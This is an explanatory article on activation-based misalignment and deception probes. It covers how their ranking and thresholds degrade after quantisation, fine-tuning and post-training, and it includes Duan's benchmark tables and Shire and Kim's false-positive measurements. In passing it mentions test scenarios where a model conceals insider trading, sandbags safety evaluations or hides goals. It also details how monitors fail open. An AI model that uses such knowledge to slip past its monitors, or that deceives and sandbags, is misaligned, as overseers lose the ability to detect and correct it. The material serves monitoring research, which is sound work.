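# Flagging a new model checkpoint as outside a misalignment probe's validated range

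## What is a misalignment probe, and what is its validated range?

A misalignment probe is a small classifier that takes a large language model's internal activations and outputs a score for some unwanted property, such as deceiving the user, having a hidden goal or having harmful intent. Similar probes detect harmful requests or private data in the prompt. Probes appeal to developers because they add little computation, since the model already computes its activations to produce text. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that using a second language model to read every exchange could instead double the running cost. Their findings informed the probes that Google DeepMind has deployed against cyber misuse in user-facing versions of Gemini.

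A probe's weakness is that it is trained on the activations of one particular model. Developers compress, retrain and replace their models, and each saved version of the weights, called a checkpoint, may arrange its activations slightly differently. A frozen probe keeps the same weights and threshold when the model changes. It still produces scores, which look much like the old ones even when they no longer mean the same thing.

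### From activations to a score

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it keeps a list of numbers, usually several thousand, called the residual stream. Each layer of the network adds to these numbers. Their values after a given layer form an activation vector, written h.

The best-studied probe is the linear one, which Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, describe as a logistic regression on the residual stream at a single layer and token. It computes

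s = w · h + b

where w is a list of weights as long as h, the dot stands for multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products, and b is a constant. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations, and s measures how far h lies along it. To fit the probe, a researcher runs labelled examples through the model (deceptive and honest answers, say), stores the activations, and adjusts w and b until the deceptive examples score high and the honest ones low.

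A probe also includes a choice of layer and a method for combining activations across a response's many tokens, often averaging. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) also standardise each activation by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation measured on the fitting prompts. When the model changes, the frozen probe keeps all these settings, including means and standard deviations that describe the old model.

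Some probes are larger, such as the small transformer that Hollinsworth and colleagues train to process many layers and tokens at once, but they still depend on one model's activations.

### Ranking and threshold

Researchers usually report a probe's quality as its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. AUROC does not depend on a choice of threshold. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means chance.

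A deployed probe needs a threshold T to determine which conversations to block or send for review. The probe flags an input when its score s is at or above T. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that the probe flags, and the true-positive rate is the share of harmful or deceptive inputs that it flags. These two rates make up the operating point. A common target is a false-positive rate of 1%, which means 10,000 false alarms on a million harmless prompts. Shire and Kim set T on a stored set of benign prompts, as the lowest score that at most 1% of them reach. With 1,000 prompts, T is near the tenth-highest score, so it depends on only a few prompts.

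An update can change a probe's error rates at a fixed threshold without changing its AUROC. For example, suppose harmless prompts score 0 on average and harmful ones 3, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of the harmless prompts and catches 75% of the harmful ones, and AUROC is 0.98. If an update lowers every score by 1, their order doesn't change, so AUROC is still 0.98, but the probe catches only 37% of the harmful prompts. If the update instead raises every score by 1, the false-positive rate rises from 1% to about 9%.

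A model update can sharply lower a probe's true-positive rate while barely changing its AUROC, so a team that tracks only AUROC could miss the drop. When Shire and Kim moved a frozen probe for harmful prompts from Mistral-7B-Instruct version 0.1 to version 0.2, its true-positive rate fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, while its AUROC fell from 0.978 to 0.973.

### The deception probe of 2025

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues at Apollo Research built the probe that much later work uses as a reference point. They fitted it to Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), the Apollo team tried several kinds of probe, and logistic regression best distinguished deceptive responses from unrelated transcripts.

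*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the probe's simple training data. Each example presents a short factual statement as the model's reply to an instruction. Every statement appears twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. The probe learns to tell which instruction preceded the statement. Training leaves out the last five tokens of each statement, so the probe cannot simply learn whether the statement is true. For example, "The blue whale is the..." stops before the claim is complete.

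Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then tested the probe on richer material, including scenarios in which the model conceals insider trading or deliberately underperforms on a safety evaluation. According to Natarajan and colleagues, the resulting AUROCs were above 0.96. The AUROC against ordinary control responses was higher, above 0.998. At a threshold set for 1% false positives, the probe missed 4% of deceptive responses on one dataset.

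That last number has not replicated well. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, rebuilt the probe at the UK AI Security Institute and could match the published result only by copying an apparent discrepancy in the released code. The probe judges a response by its average score over tokens, but the code set the threshold from individual token scores pooled across all the control responses. When they set the threshold from whole-response averages instead, the true-positive rate on the Roleplaying dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%. The AUROC stayed the same because the correction changes only the threshold, not the scores.

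A probe's validated range is the set of checkpoints, inputs and thresholds for which someone has measured its error rates and found them acceptable. For the 2025 probe, that range covers one Llama checkpoint, a handful of constructed scenarios, and a threshold that needed correcting. It does not include later Llama models or customers' fine-tunes of the same checkpoint.

The definition includes inputs because a probe can fail even when the model has not changed. Natarajan and colleagues repeated the 2025 recipe on Gemma 2 9B, a smaller Google model. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.984 on a game in which the prompt explicitly tells the model to lie. On one part of MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict what they know, the same probe on the same checkpoint scored 0.374, which is worse than guessing because it tended to rank honest answers as more deceptive than lies. In *Pressure-Testing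 Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) found that deception probes had near-perfect AUROC on clean data, but their performance dropped sharply when the style of the text changed, unless the training data had included varied styles. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones.

Deception probes are especially hard to validate. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that the field lacks examples anyone can confidently label as strategic deception. A model that lies inside a fictional scenario may only be following an instruction to play a part. A model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user's name is Alice may have learned a reflex, without aiming to mislead anyone. Because a deception probe's error rates are measured on examples like these, it is unknown how well they apply to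 a model that schemes on its own account, even before any update.

Hollinsworth and colleagues avoid part of this problem by targeting only statements that the model itself takes to be false. They trained on about 153,000 transcripts and report an AUROC of 98.7% on SHADE-Arena, a test in which agents carry out hidden side tasks. They separate two kinds of falsehood, which matters for retesting. In the first, the transcript contradicts the statement, so the label stays valid whichever model the probe monitors. The second depends on what the model believes, so when two models deny having the same hidden goal in the same words, one may be lying and the other honest. Their test cases for this second kind include model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known misaligned behaviour, and ordinary open-weight models that lie about politically sensitive topics under pressure.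 If the checkpoint changes, someone has to establish what the new one believes before its denials can serve as test data. A harmful prompt remains harmful after the update, which is one reason most of the direct evidence on frozen probes concerns harmful prompts, private data and refusals.

### How a checkpoint changes

Quantisation stores each weight at lower precision, in 8 or 4 bits, to make the model cheaper to run. It is the mildest of the changes in its intent, which is to leave the model's behaviour the same.

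Fine-tuning continues training on new data. Full fine-tuning may alter every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves each original weight matrix W unchanged and learns a small correction BA, so the model uses W + BA. B and A are thin matrices with far fewer entries than W. The developer can keep the correction as a separate adapter or merge it into the weights. QLoRA trains such an adapter on top of a quantised model. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested twelve updates from these families and found that frozen probes mostly still worked after quantisation but often degraded after fine-tuning.

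Developers also put a model through several stages of post-training before they release it. A base model, which has only learned to continue text, first goes through supervised fine-tuning on example answers. Preference training then raises the probability of answers that people or other models prefer; direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common method. Reinforcement learning rewards outputs that score well on some measure. If a developer fits a probe at one stage and releases the model after a later one, they have updated the model since fitting the probe.

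A new release can change more than the weights. Versions 0.1 and 0.2 of Mistral-7B-Instruct also differ in the settings that control how the model encodes word positions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, unlike its predecessor, adds a default block of system text before the conversation, so the two models receive different input for the same user prompt. Shire and Kim count all these changes as part of the update, which is reasonable because a deployer receives them together with the weights.

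If a larger model has longer activation vectors, the old probe cannot be run on it at all, because w has too few entries to compute w · h. Shire and Kim left out the step from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 for this reason. The training data, the type of probe, and perhaps a layer at a similar relative depth can be reused to train a probe for the new model, but it will be a new probe with its own error rates.

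### A flag for the whole checkpoint

An out-of-range flag is a warning that a probe's measured error rates may no longer hold for a checkpoint. It is computed for the checkpoint as a whole, whereas the more familiar input check compares a single incoming prompt with the validation prompts and flags it if it looks unusual. An input check might well catch a long document, for example, if the probe was validated only on short ones.

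After an update, the prompts may all still be ordinary. But the new checkpoint represents the same question about a train timetable with a different vector, and the frozen w turns that vector into a different score. A check on the text can't detect this change because the text is the same. A check on activations may instead flag every prompt as unusual, because its reference data come from the old checkpoint.

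A checkpoint flag therefore compares models. The most direct measure is activation drift, the change in activations on the same prompts between two checkpoints. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) summarises such a comparison as a similarity score from 0 to 1. Weight distance measures how much two checkpoints' parameters differ and requires no prompts. The simplest method is to check what kind of training took place. Any of these can appear accurate on the updates that a researcher used to choose its cut-off. The fair test is a held-out training run, which produces a separately trained model that played no part in fitting the probe, the flag or the cut-off.

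### Four outcomes after an update

A frozen probe can come out of an update in four conditions.

| Condition | Frozen probe's AUROC | Error rates at T | New probe fitted to the new checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| The probe still works | Holds | Hold | Little or no better |
| The threshold is wrong | Holds | Move | Ranks about as well; a new T is enough |
| The direction is wrong | Falls | Usually move | Ranks well again |
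| The signal is gone | Falls | Usually move | Also ranks poorly |

Researchers call a frozen probe stale when its AUROC has fallen past a stated limit. Duan counts a probe as stale if its AUROC started at 0.75 or higher and then either fell by at least 0.05 or ended below 0.70. A wrong threshold does not make a probe stale by this standard, however many false alarms it causes. The frozen probe is not stale on the new Mistral release by the same standard.

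When a probe loses its ranking, the cause seems to be a wrong direction much more often than a lost signal, at least for the targets Duan studied. In 42 test cases, Duan fitted new probes to the updated activations, and they recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. The activations still separated harmful from harmless, or private from not private, but along a different direction. In such cases, the frozen probe may work again after realignment, which maps the new activations back to the old model's coordinates.

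The boundary between the last two rows is not sharp. "Gone" means only that this type of probe can't find the signal at this layer; another layer might still carry it. A signal can also weaken without disappearing, so that harmful and harmless scores move closer together. Shire and Kim cite work on constructed scores in which resetting the threshold recovered most of the accuracy lost to a uniform shift, but less than half of the accuracy lost to this kind of weakening.

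With enough labelled examples, it is routine to tell the four conditions apart by scoring the examples on the new checkpoint, comparing AUROC and the error rates at T with the old values, and fitting a new probe if AUROC has dropped. Getting the labelled examples is the hard part. Benign prompts are enough to measure the false-positive rate, but measuring the true-positive rate requires positive examples, and for deception those may have to be made and verified again for every checkpoint. The practical question is therefore whether a measurement that takes little work can separate a working probe from a failing one, and ideally one kind of failure from another, before anyone does the labelled retest. Duan built a predictor of this kind and describes its role as "triage, not certification".

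## How often does a probe fail after its model is updated?

The frozen probes that Duan tested failed in about 45% of cases after fine-tuning and about 2% after quantisation. Researchers who moved probes between publicly released models saw far fewer losses in ranking performance, often none, although the false-positive rate at a fixed threshold frequently changed. The failure rate therefore depends on more than the type of update, and a different failure rate can make a useful flag nearly worthless.

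### Duan's benchmark

Duan first fitted linear probes for four targets on two open-weight chat models, Google's Gemma-2-2B-it and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The harmfulness probe separates harmful from harmless prompts in WildGuardMix, a public set of labelled prompts. The privacy probe detects concrete personal details in text. The refusal probe uses XSTest, a test suite containing unsafe requests and safe ones that use the same alarming words, such as asking how to kill a Python process. The high-stakes probe uses artificial prompts that keep the topic fixed and vary how much is at stake.

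All four probes read the last token of the prompt, before the model begins its answer. Duan fitted each probe at six layers, five times per layer, using a different random subset of the training examples each time. Each target had at most 1,000 examples, 30% of which were used for testing.

The twelve updates are five kinds of quantisation and seven fine-tunes. Duan trained one LoRA adapter on general instructions, one on refusals and one on rewriting text to remove personal details. Merging each adapter into the weights gives three more updates. The seventh fine-tune is a QLoRA adapter trained on safety data. Every combination of two models, four targets, twelve updates, six layers and five repeats would give 2,880 test cases, but three of the quantised versions existed only for Qwen, which left 2,520.

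Duan compared each frozen probe's AUROC before and after the update on the same test prompts. Duan set the staleness limits before the full run and calls a probe unusable if its AUROC ends below 0.70. Every unusable probe's AUROC had also fallen by at least 0.05, so the stale column below counts the probes whose AUROC fell by at least that much.

| Update | Cases | Median change in AUROC | Stale | Unusable |
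|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation to 8 or 4 bits (INT8, NF4) | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Weight-only quantisation (GPTQ, AWQ) | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantised weights and activations (W8A8) | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA, separate adapter | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.75% |

The typical LoRA case lost a little under 0.04, which is inside the limit, yet 43% of cases crossed it. Some combinations of target and layer lost a great deal and others almost nothing. For any limit between 0.03 and 0.07, fewer than 7% of quantisation cases cross it, compared with more than 35% for every kind of LoRA. Duan also trained the safety adapter from three random seeds, and the median change varied by at most 0.024 between them, so one unlucky run does not explain the result. However, 0.024 is about half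 the limit and could decide whether a borderline probe counts as stale.

These percentages are less precise than they look. The 2,520 cases come from only 21 updated checkpoints, each tested 120 times with overlapping probes and prompts. Duan's 95% confidence interval for LoRA, from 39.8% to 47.0%, is too narrow as a forecast for the next fine-tune because it was calculated as if the 720 cases were independent.

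Six of the 14 fine-tuned checkpoints are merged copies of others, and probes fail on them where they fail on the originals because both perform the same calculation. For an input x, a layer with a separate adapter computes Wx + B(Ax) and a merged layer computes (W + BA)x, which is equal apart from rounding. Of the cases that went stale under either form, 98% went stale under both. Duan included the merged copies as a control, and the match indicates that the change in the weights causes the failures, however the developer serves the adapter. But the merged copies add almost no independent evidence about how often fine-tuning breaks probes. Without them, 441 of 960 fine-tuned cases (46%) went stale.

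QLoRA has the highest rate, and Duan concludes that adapting a quantised model is especially risky. But Duan trained the QLoRA adapter only on safety data, while the LoRA figure averages over three kinds of data, so the choice of data may explain some of the ten-point gap.

*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) reports a smaller test of the same kind. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-3B to refuse harmful requests, using LoRA and QLoRA, lowered the AUROC of frozen probes by roughly 0.08 to 0.10. Quantisation alone caused no comparable drop. These results support Duan's main contrast on a model outside the original benchmark.

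### Which probes fail most

Whether a probe fails depends almost as much on what it detects as on the type of update. Privacy probes account for 360 of Duan's 768 stale cases, and refusal probes account for 50.

| Target | Median AUROC before the update | Stale, all updates | Stale, fine-tunes only | Unusable, all updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.848 | 57.1% | 82–86% | 28.4% |
| Harmfulness | 0.946 | 35.9% | 50–54% | 4.3% |
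| High stakes | 0.983 | 21.0% | 31% | 4.0% |
| Refusal | 0.993 | 7.9% | 8–12% | 0% |

The fine-tune column is calculated from Duan's totals. Each target has 420 fine-tuned cases. Only 16 quantised cases went stale across all targets, so at least 344 of the 360 stale privacy cases came after fine-tuning. The high-stakes row has an exact figure because none of the 16 involved a high-stakes probe.

Duan offers two reasons why the privacy probes are weak. The probes depend on a narrow feature of the text, which fine-tuning may displace more easily than a broad one like harmfulness, and two of the seven fine-tunes retrain the model on the same text that these probes read. The privacy probes also start lower, so a fall of 0.15 makes the typical one unusable, while the typical refusal probe would have to fall by 0.29.

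The good result for refusal probes is less secure. Duan takes it as evidence that retraining a behaviour doesn't necessarily make the matching probe stale. But Bakker and Louizos also used XSTest prompts, and their probes lost enough AUROC after refusal training to count as stale by Duan's standard. The studies used different models and training data, and either difference could explain the conflicting results. Duan's figure is therefore not a good enough reason for a developer to skip retesting refusal probes.

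How the targets rank also depends on the measure. When Duan measured true-positive rates at 1% false positives, high-stakes probes had the largest median loss, at 11.7 percentage points, compared with 6.7 for privacy probes. These figures are rough, because a test set of about 300 prompts contains some 150 negative examples, so a 1% false-positive rate allows only one or two false positives.

All of these probes read the prompt, but deception probes usually read the model's response. In a side check of 12 cases, Duan found that response probes lost 0.082 AUROC and prompt probes lost 0.030. Twelve cases are too few to establish a failure rate, but they give no reason to expect deception probes to do better than the probes in the main results.

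### Released models

Shire and Kim applied Duan's criteria to 16 updates between publicly released checkpoints, testing two of the updates on two datasets, for a total of 18 cases. None of the 18 probes went stale, and the largest change in AUROC was 0.0058. They used WildGuardMix in eleven cases. Duan built harmfulness probes from the same source, and those went stale in about half of the fine-tuned cases.

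Tsatsos (2026) reached a similar result in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*. He fitted harmful-request probes to four base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and applied each probe to two successors of its base model. One was the developer's own chat model, and the other was a reasoning model that DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 examples curated with its R1 model. The change in AUROC ranged from −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest and from −0.015 to +0.053 on a separate set of prompts, so none of the eight successors would make the probe stale.

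The amount of training cannot explain why Duan saw so many more failures, because turning a base model into a chat or reasoning model is a larger change than adding a small adapter. Using LoRA does not explain it either. Shire and Kim also trained nine LoRA versions of Mistral-7B, and at their chosen layer the average probe went stale on none of them.

The gap more likely comes from how the researchers built their probes. Shire and Kim fitted each probe on 3,200 prompts, averaged the activations over many tokens, and chose the layer that worked best before the update. Tsatsos averaged over the last eight tokens and also selected a good layer. Duan read a single token, had at most 700 training prompts per target, and counted all six layers equally. Such choices affected Shire and Kim's own results. The largest fall in AUROC grew to 0.106 when they included every layer they had tested, and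 to 0.157 when they also relaxed the penalty that keeps the probe's weights small. Still, only two of 156 combinations of update and layer met Duan's criteria for failure, so the choice of layer can account for only part of the gap.

Error rates changed even though AUROC was stable. At a threshold set for 1% false positives, the false-positive rate at least doubled in ten of Shire and Kim's 18 cases and fell by more than half in one. The largest increase, from 1.01% to 15.12%, was between the base version of Mistral-7B and its chat version. The failure rate across the 18 cases is therefore zero when judged by AUROC, but 61% when judged by whether the false-positive rate at least doubled or fell by more than half. Duan did not report false-positive rates at a frozen threshold, so the low failure rate for quantisation applies only to ranking. Shire and Kim also describe an anonymous 2026 submission,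 *Frozen input-harm probes under compression*, in which a probe flagged fewer prompts at a fixed threshold after pruning, a form of compression that removes some of the weights.

### Post-training, stage by stage

Two other anonymous submissions from October 2026 track frozen probes across a developer's own post-training. Both were under review when Shire and Kim summarised them, so their results are provisional.

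*Fighting the drift* compares the frozen probe with a new probe fitted to each checkpoint, at the supervised, preference and reinforcement-learning stages of two open models, OLMo-3 7B and Qwen3-4B. The comparison uses AUROC and the true-positive rate at 1% false positives. Most of the gap between the two probes appears after supervised fine-tuning.

*The base case* fits probes at every training stage of OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B, then tests each one, without retraining, on the other stages and on further fine-tunes of the final model. The probes keep their ranking of inputs, but the threshold needed for 5% false positives shifts. Updating a post-trained model shifts it less than updating the base model. According to the submission's full title, probes trained on the base model withstand later training best, which is compatible with a large threshold shift after the first stage.

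Shire and Kim's measurements on OLMo-2 7B fit this pattern. The false-positive rate at a frozen threshold rose almost sixfold when the base model went through supervised fine-tuning. It then rose by about 5% in the preference stage and 6% in the reinforcement-learning stage, each relative to the rate just before that stage. On Tülu 3, a post-trained version of Llama 3.1, the preference stage lowered the rate by 22% and the final stage by about 10%. The large rise on OLMo-2 is confounded, however, because the base model received prompts as raw text and the fine-tuned model received the same prompts in a chat format. Shire and Kim could not separate the effect of the format from the effect of the training.

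Two other studies of OLMo models also place the main internal change at supervised fine-tuning, though neither measures how often frozen probes fail. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) studies probes for whether a model recognises that it is being tested, which is closer to hidden goals than harmful prompts are. It fitted a new probe at each training stage and compared the probes' directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The directions after supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reasoning training matched at 0.998 or more, but the base model's direction matched them at only 0.72 in the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.83 in the 32-billion one. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tests how well probes can read information that a model must keep track of within a prompt. On OLMo-2-7B,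 probe accuracy rose from 0.787 to 0.953 at the supervised stage and then levelled off.

Reinforcement learning alone seems to change a model's activations very little, at least in the open models that researchers have examined. Tsatsos left checkpoints trained only by reinforcement learning out of his main study because their activations were too close to the base model's to test whether a probe survives a real change. The cosine similarity was at least 0.9998 for each prompt.

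This pattern is mildly reassuring for deception probes, because developers usually fit them to finished chat models, as Apollo did in 2025, after the most disruptive stage of training. But Duan's adapters also started from finished chat models, and nearly half of the frozen probes went stale. The small changes after preference training and reinforcement learning therefore do not show that a customer's later fine-tune will be harmless to the probe.

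### Flag every fine-tune

The simplest out-of-range flag ignores activations and weights altogether. It flags every fine-tuned checkpoint and passes every quantised one. Applied to Duan's cases, the rule gives these counts:

| | Probe stale | Probe not stale | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned: flag | 752 | 928 | 1,680 |
| Quantised: pass | 16 | 824 | 840 |
| Total | 768 | 1,752 | 2,520 |

The rule catches 752 of the 768 stale probes (98%), including every unusable one. But it also flags 928 probes that still rank well, 53% of all such probes, so only 45% of its alarms are correct. A team that followed the rule would retest every probe after every fine-tune and find that more than half still work.

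Any more elaborate flag has to beat this rule, and an overall score may not show whether it does. Suppose a measure of activation drift were large for every fine-tune and small for every quantised model, but unrelated to which fine-tunes break probes. It would still have an AUROC of 0.72 for predicting stale probes on Duan's full set of cases, because it separates fine-tunes from quantised models. Among the fine-tunes alone, its AUROC would be 0.5. A useful test of a flag therefore reports its performance within fine-tunes.

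How far an alarm can be trusted also depends on the base rate of stale probes. For example, a flag might catch 90% of stale probes and correctly pass 80% of the others. Among 1,000 fine-tuned cases at Duan's rate, 448 probes are stale. The flag would catch 403 of them and raise 110 false alarms, so 79% of its alarms would be correct. Among 1,000 quantised cases, only 19 probes are stale. The flag would catch 17 of them and raise 196 false alarms, so 8% of its alarms would be correct. On updates like those that Shire and Kim and Tsatsos studied, where no probe went stale, every alarm about ranking would be false.

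The simple rule does better on those released models if the concern is the threshold. All 18 of Shire and Kim's cases involve further training, so the rule would flag them all. Eleven of those flags would be correct and seven would be false alarms, counting a flag as correct if the false-positive rate changed by at least a factor of two. Four of the seven false alarms come from preference and reinforcement-learning stages, which suggests that a rule with finer categories of training could do better.

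Knowing what a probe detects also helps predict whether it is stale. If a team flagged only privacy and harmfulness probes after a fine-tune, about 69% of its alarms on Duan's cases would be correct, up from 45%, and it would still catch about three-quarters of the stale probes. This comparison favors the narrower rule, because the rule was based on the same data. After fine-tuning, more than 80% of Duan's privacy probes were stale, compared with roughly 10% of the refusal probes. The two often differed on the same checkpoint, so a single flag for the whole checkpoint would be wrong about one of them.

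## What changes inside the model when a probe fails?

An update harms a linear probe only if it changes activations along the direction the probe uses, because changes in other directions don't affect the score. Some harmful changes make the ranking of prompts less accurate, while others preserve the ranking but move prompts across the threshold. The new model's activations usually still contain the signal the probe was trained to detect, but not always.

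### How each kind of movement changes the score

Suppose a prompt produces the activation h in the old model and h′ in the new one. The constant b cancels, so the probe's score changes by

s′ − s = w · (h′ − h)

Movement at right angles to w adds nothing to this product, however large it is. To compare different kinds of movement, suppose the update does the same thing to every prompt, h′ = Ah + c, where A is a matrix and c is a fixed vector. Then

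s′ = w · (Ah + c) + b = (Aᵀw) · h + (b + w · c)

where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped. Running the frozen probe on the new model therefore gives the same scores as running a different probe on the old model, with direction Aᵀw and constant b + w · c. The ranking is safe as long as Aᵀw points the same way as w.

**Translation** adds c to every activation and changes nothing else. Every score moves by the same amount, w · c, so AUROC stays the same, but some prompts cross the threshold T.

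**Uniform rescaling** multiplies every activation by a positive number k. The new score is b + k(s − b), which keeps the prompts in the same order but moves their scores farther from b or closer to it. AUROC again stays the same, but the error rates change. If the update stretches some coordinates more than others, Aᵀw changes direction and the ranking can get worse.

**Rotation** turns the activations without changing their lengths or the angles between them. If w pointed from the average harmless activation to the average harmful one, and the update turns that line by an angle θ, the average gap between harmful and harmless scores shrinks by a factor of cos θ. If scores are normally distributed with the same standard deviation σ in both groups, AUROC is Φ(gap / (σ√2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so a smaller gap lowers AUROC.

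**Loss of signal** brings the harmful and harmless activations themselves closer together, so no direction separates them as well as before.

The table shows the effect of these changes on a probe whose scores average 0 for harmless prompts and 3 for harmful ones, with a standard deviation of 1 and a threshold of 2.33. The example assumes that b is 0, that the activations have the same spread in every direction, and that the rotation is centered on the average harmless activation.

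| Change | AUROC, frozen probe | False-positive rate | True-positive rate | AUROC, new probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 1% | 75% | 0.98 |
| Translation that raises scores by 1 | 0.98 | 9% | 95% | 0.98 |
| Rescaling by 1.5 | 0.98 | 6% | 93% | 0.98 |
| Rotation by 60° | 0.86 | 1% | 20% | 0.98 |
| Half the signal lost | 0.86 | 1% | 20% | 0.86 |

A frozen probe fails in the same way whether the signal has rotated to a new direction or been lost. Distinguishing the two cases requires fitting a new probe to the updated model with fresh labels.

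In this example, the line can turn a good deal before the probe would be called stale. A 30° turn lowers AUROC by less than 0.02, and it takes a turn of about 45° to lower AUROC by 0.05. At 45°, though, the true-positive rate has dropped from 75% to 42%, and changing the threshold can't restore it without more false alarms. Duan's results show the same imbalance. The median harmfulness probe lost 0.024 of AUROC across all updates, but its true-positive rate at 1% false positives fell by 10 percentage points.

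Real activations vary more in some directions than in others, which makes some probes much more fragile. If w turns by 10° towards a direction in which activations vary ten times as much, the extra variation adds noise to the scores, and AUROC in the example falls from 0.98 to 0.85. Duan suggests that privacy probes become outdated so often partly because the presence of a name or phone number may be encoded in a low-variance direction. This is a guess, because Duan did not measure which directions moved.

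### Public updates mostly moved prompts across the threshold

Shire and Kim examined what happens to the threshold in 18 cases where developers released a new version of a model. They measured the false-positive rate before and after each update on harmless prompts not used to set T. They repeated this with 1,000 random splits of the harmless prompts and averaged the ratio of the two rates. A probe "fails closed" if the rate at least doubles, because it then blocks prompts it used to allow. It "fails open" if the rate falls to half or less.

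In the first of the study's two phases, Shire and Kim tested six updates from a base model to its chat version and one from base Llama 3 to base Llama 3.1. They used Aegis 2.0, another public set of labelled prompts, and repeated two of the updates on WildGuardMix, for a total of nine cases. The probe failed closed in eight of them.

The nine updates in the second phase were four new releases of chat models and five steps in the post-training of OLMo-2 and Tülu 3, all tested on WildGuardMix. Here the probe failed closed in two cases and open in one. These six cases show the range of results:

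| Update | Ratio of false-positive rates | True-positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base to chat (Aegis 2.0) | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to chat | 6.8 | 41.3% → 68.1% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, both base | 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to chat | 1.6 | 37.1% → 42.7% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini | 1.2 | 73.2% → 74.1% | 0.978 → 0.977 |
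| Mistral-7B-Instruct 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

The first row shows the rise from 1.01% to 15.12% mentioned earlier. The ratio in the table is higher than 15 because Shire and Kim averaged the ratios from the individual divisions. If the scores were normally distributed and kept their spread, a rise from 1% to 15% would require the average harmless score to move up by about 1.3 standard deviations.

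The true-positive rate rose in all ten cases that failed closed, but those probes also raised many more false alarms. In the case that failed open, the true-positive and false-positive rates both fell by about as much as a downward shift of one standard deviation would produce. An operator would probably notice a fifteenfold rise in blocked users, but it is much easier to overlook a probe that flags fewer prompts and misses almost two-thirds of the harmful ones.

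Shire and Kim also checked whether a similar change could arise without any update by running one set of Mistral weights on two kinds of graphics processor. The ratio of false-positive rates stayed between 0.9995 and 1.0029 at every layer they tested. The problem is not limited to linear probes. A small neural network trained on the same activations failed closed in seven of the nine first-phase cases, compared with eight for the linear probe.

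### Why the two phases are hard to compare

The experiment can't establish whether turning a base model into a chat model is riskier for a threshold than updating a finished chat model. The first phase, which tested the change from base to chat, had eight failures in nine cases, and the second, which tested updates to chat models, had three in nine, but the phases also differed in other ways. In the first phase, both models received the raw text of each prompt, and the probe averaged over all its tokens. In the second, chat models received the prompt in their own chat format, and the probe averaged over the user's words only. The phases also used different mixes of datasets. Shire and Kim chose the second-phase updates by a rule they had recorded before seeing any second-phase evaluation scores, but they had no such rule for the first phase.

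Input format is a particular problem for the two second-phase cases that failed closed, OLMo-2's supervised fine-tuning and the step from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, because the text the model received changed together with its weights. When Shire and Kim instead fitted probes to the last token position of the formatted prompt, neither case failed closed. The Llama case failed open, as did the updates to Mistral and Qwen, and the other six stayed within the limits. They also chose a new layer for each probe, so reading position may not be the only cause of the difference. Still, the same update can make one probe too strict and another too lenient.

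The count of eight also depends on the random division and the target false-positive rate. In three of the eight cases, the ratio fell below 2 in some of the random divisions. At a 5% target, only five of the 18 cases failed closed and one failed open. The ratio tends to be smaller at a looser target because a given shift in scores has a larger proportional effect farther out in the tail. For normally distributed scores, an upward shift of half a standard deviation multiplies a 1% false-positive rate by 3.4 and a 5% rate by 2.5.

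### Two numbers account for most of the change

Translation and uniform rescaling can change a set of scores in only two ways, by moving its average and by widening or narrowing its spread. Shire and Kim tested whether these two changes are enough to explain the new false-positive rates. Their two-moment model takes each harmless prompt's old score x and replaces it with

x̃ = μ₁ + (x − μ₀) × σ₁/σ₀

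where μ₀ and σ₀ are the average and standard deviation of the harmless scores before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ are the same quantities afterwards. The share of these adjusted scores at or above T is the modelled false-positive rate. For example, if the average rises from 0 to 0.5 and the standard deviation from 1 to 1.2, a prompt that scored 1.6 moves to 2.42 and crosses a threshold of 2.33. With normal scores, the false-positive rate would rise from 1% to 6.4%. The shift in the average alone would raise it to only 3.4%.

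Before they had any evaluation scores from the second phase, Shire and Kim recorded a prediction that the model would come within a factor of 1.5 of the measured change in at least 80% of cases. They tested seven layers for each of the nine updates, or 63 cases, and the model came that close in 57 (90.5%). A version that used only the shift in the average did so in 46 (73%).

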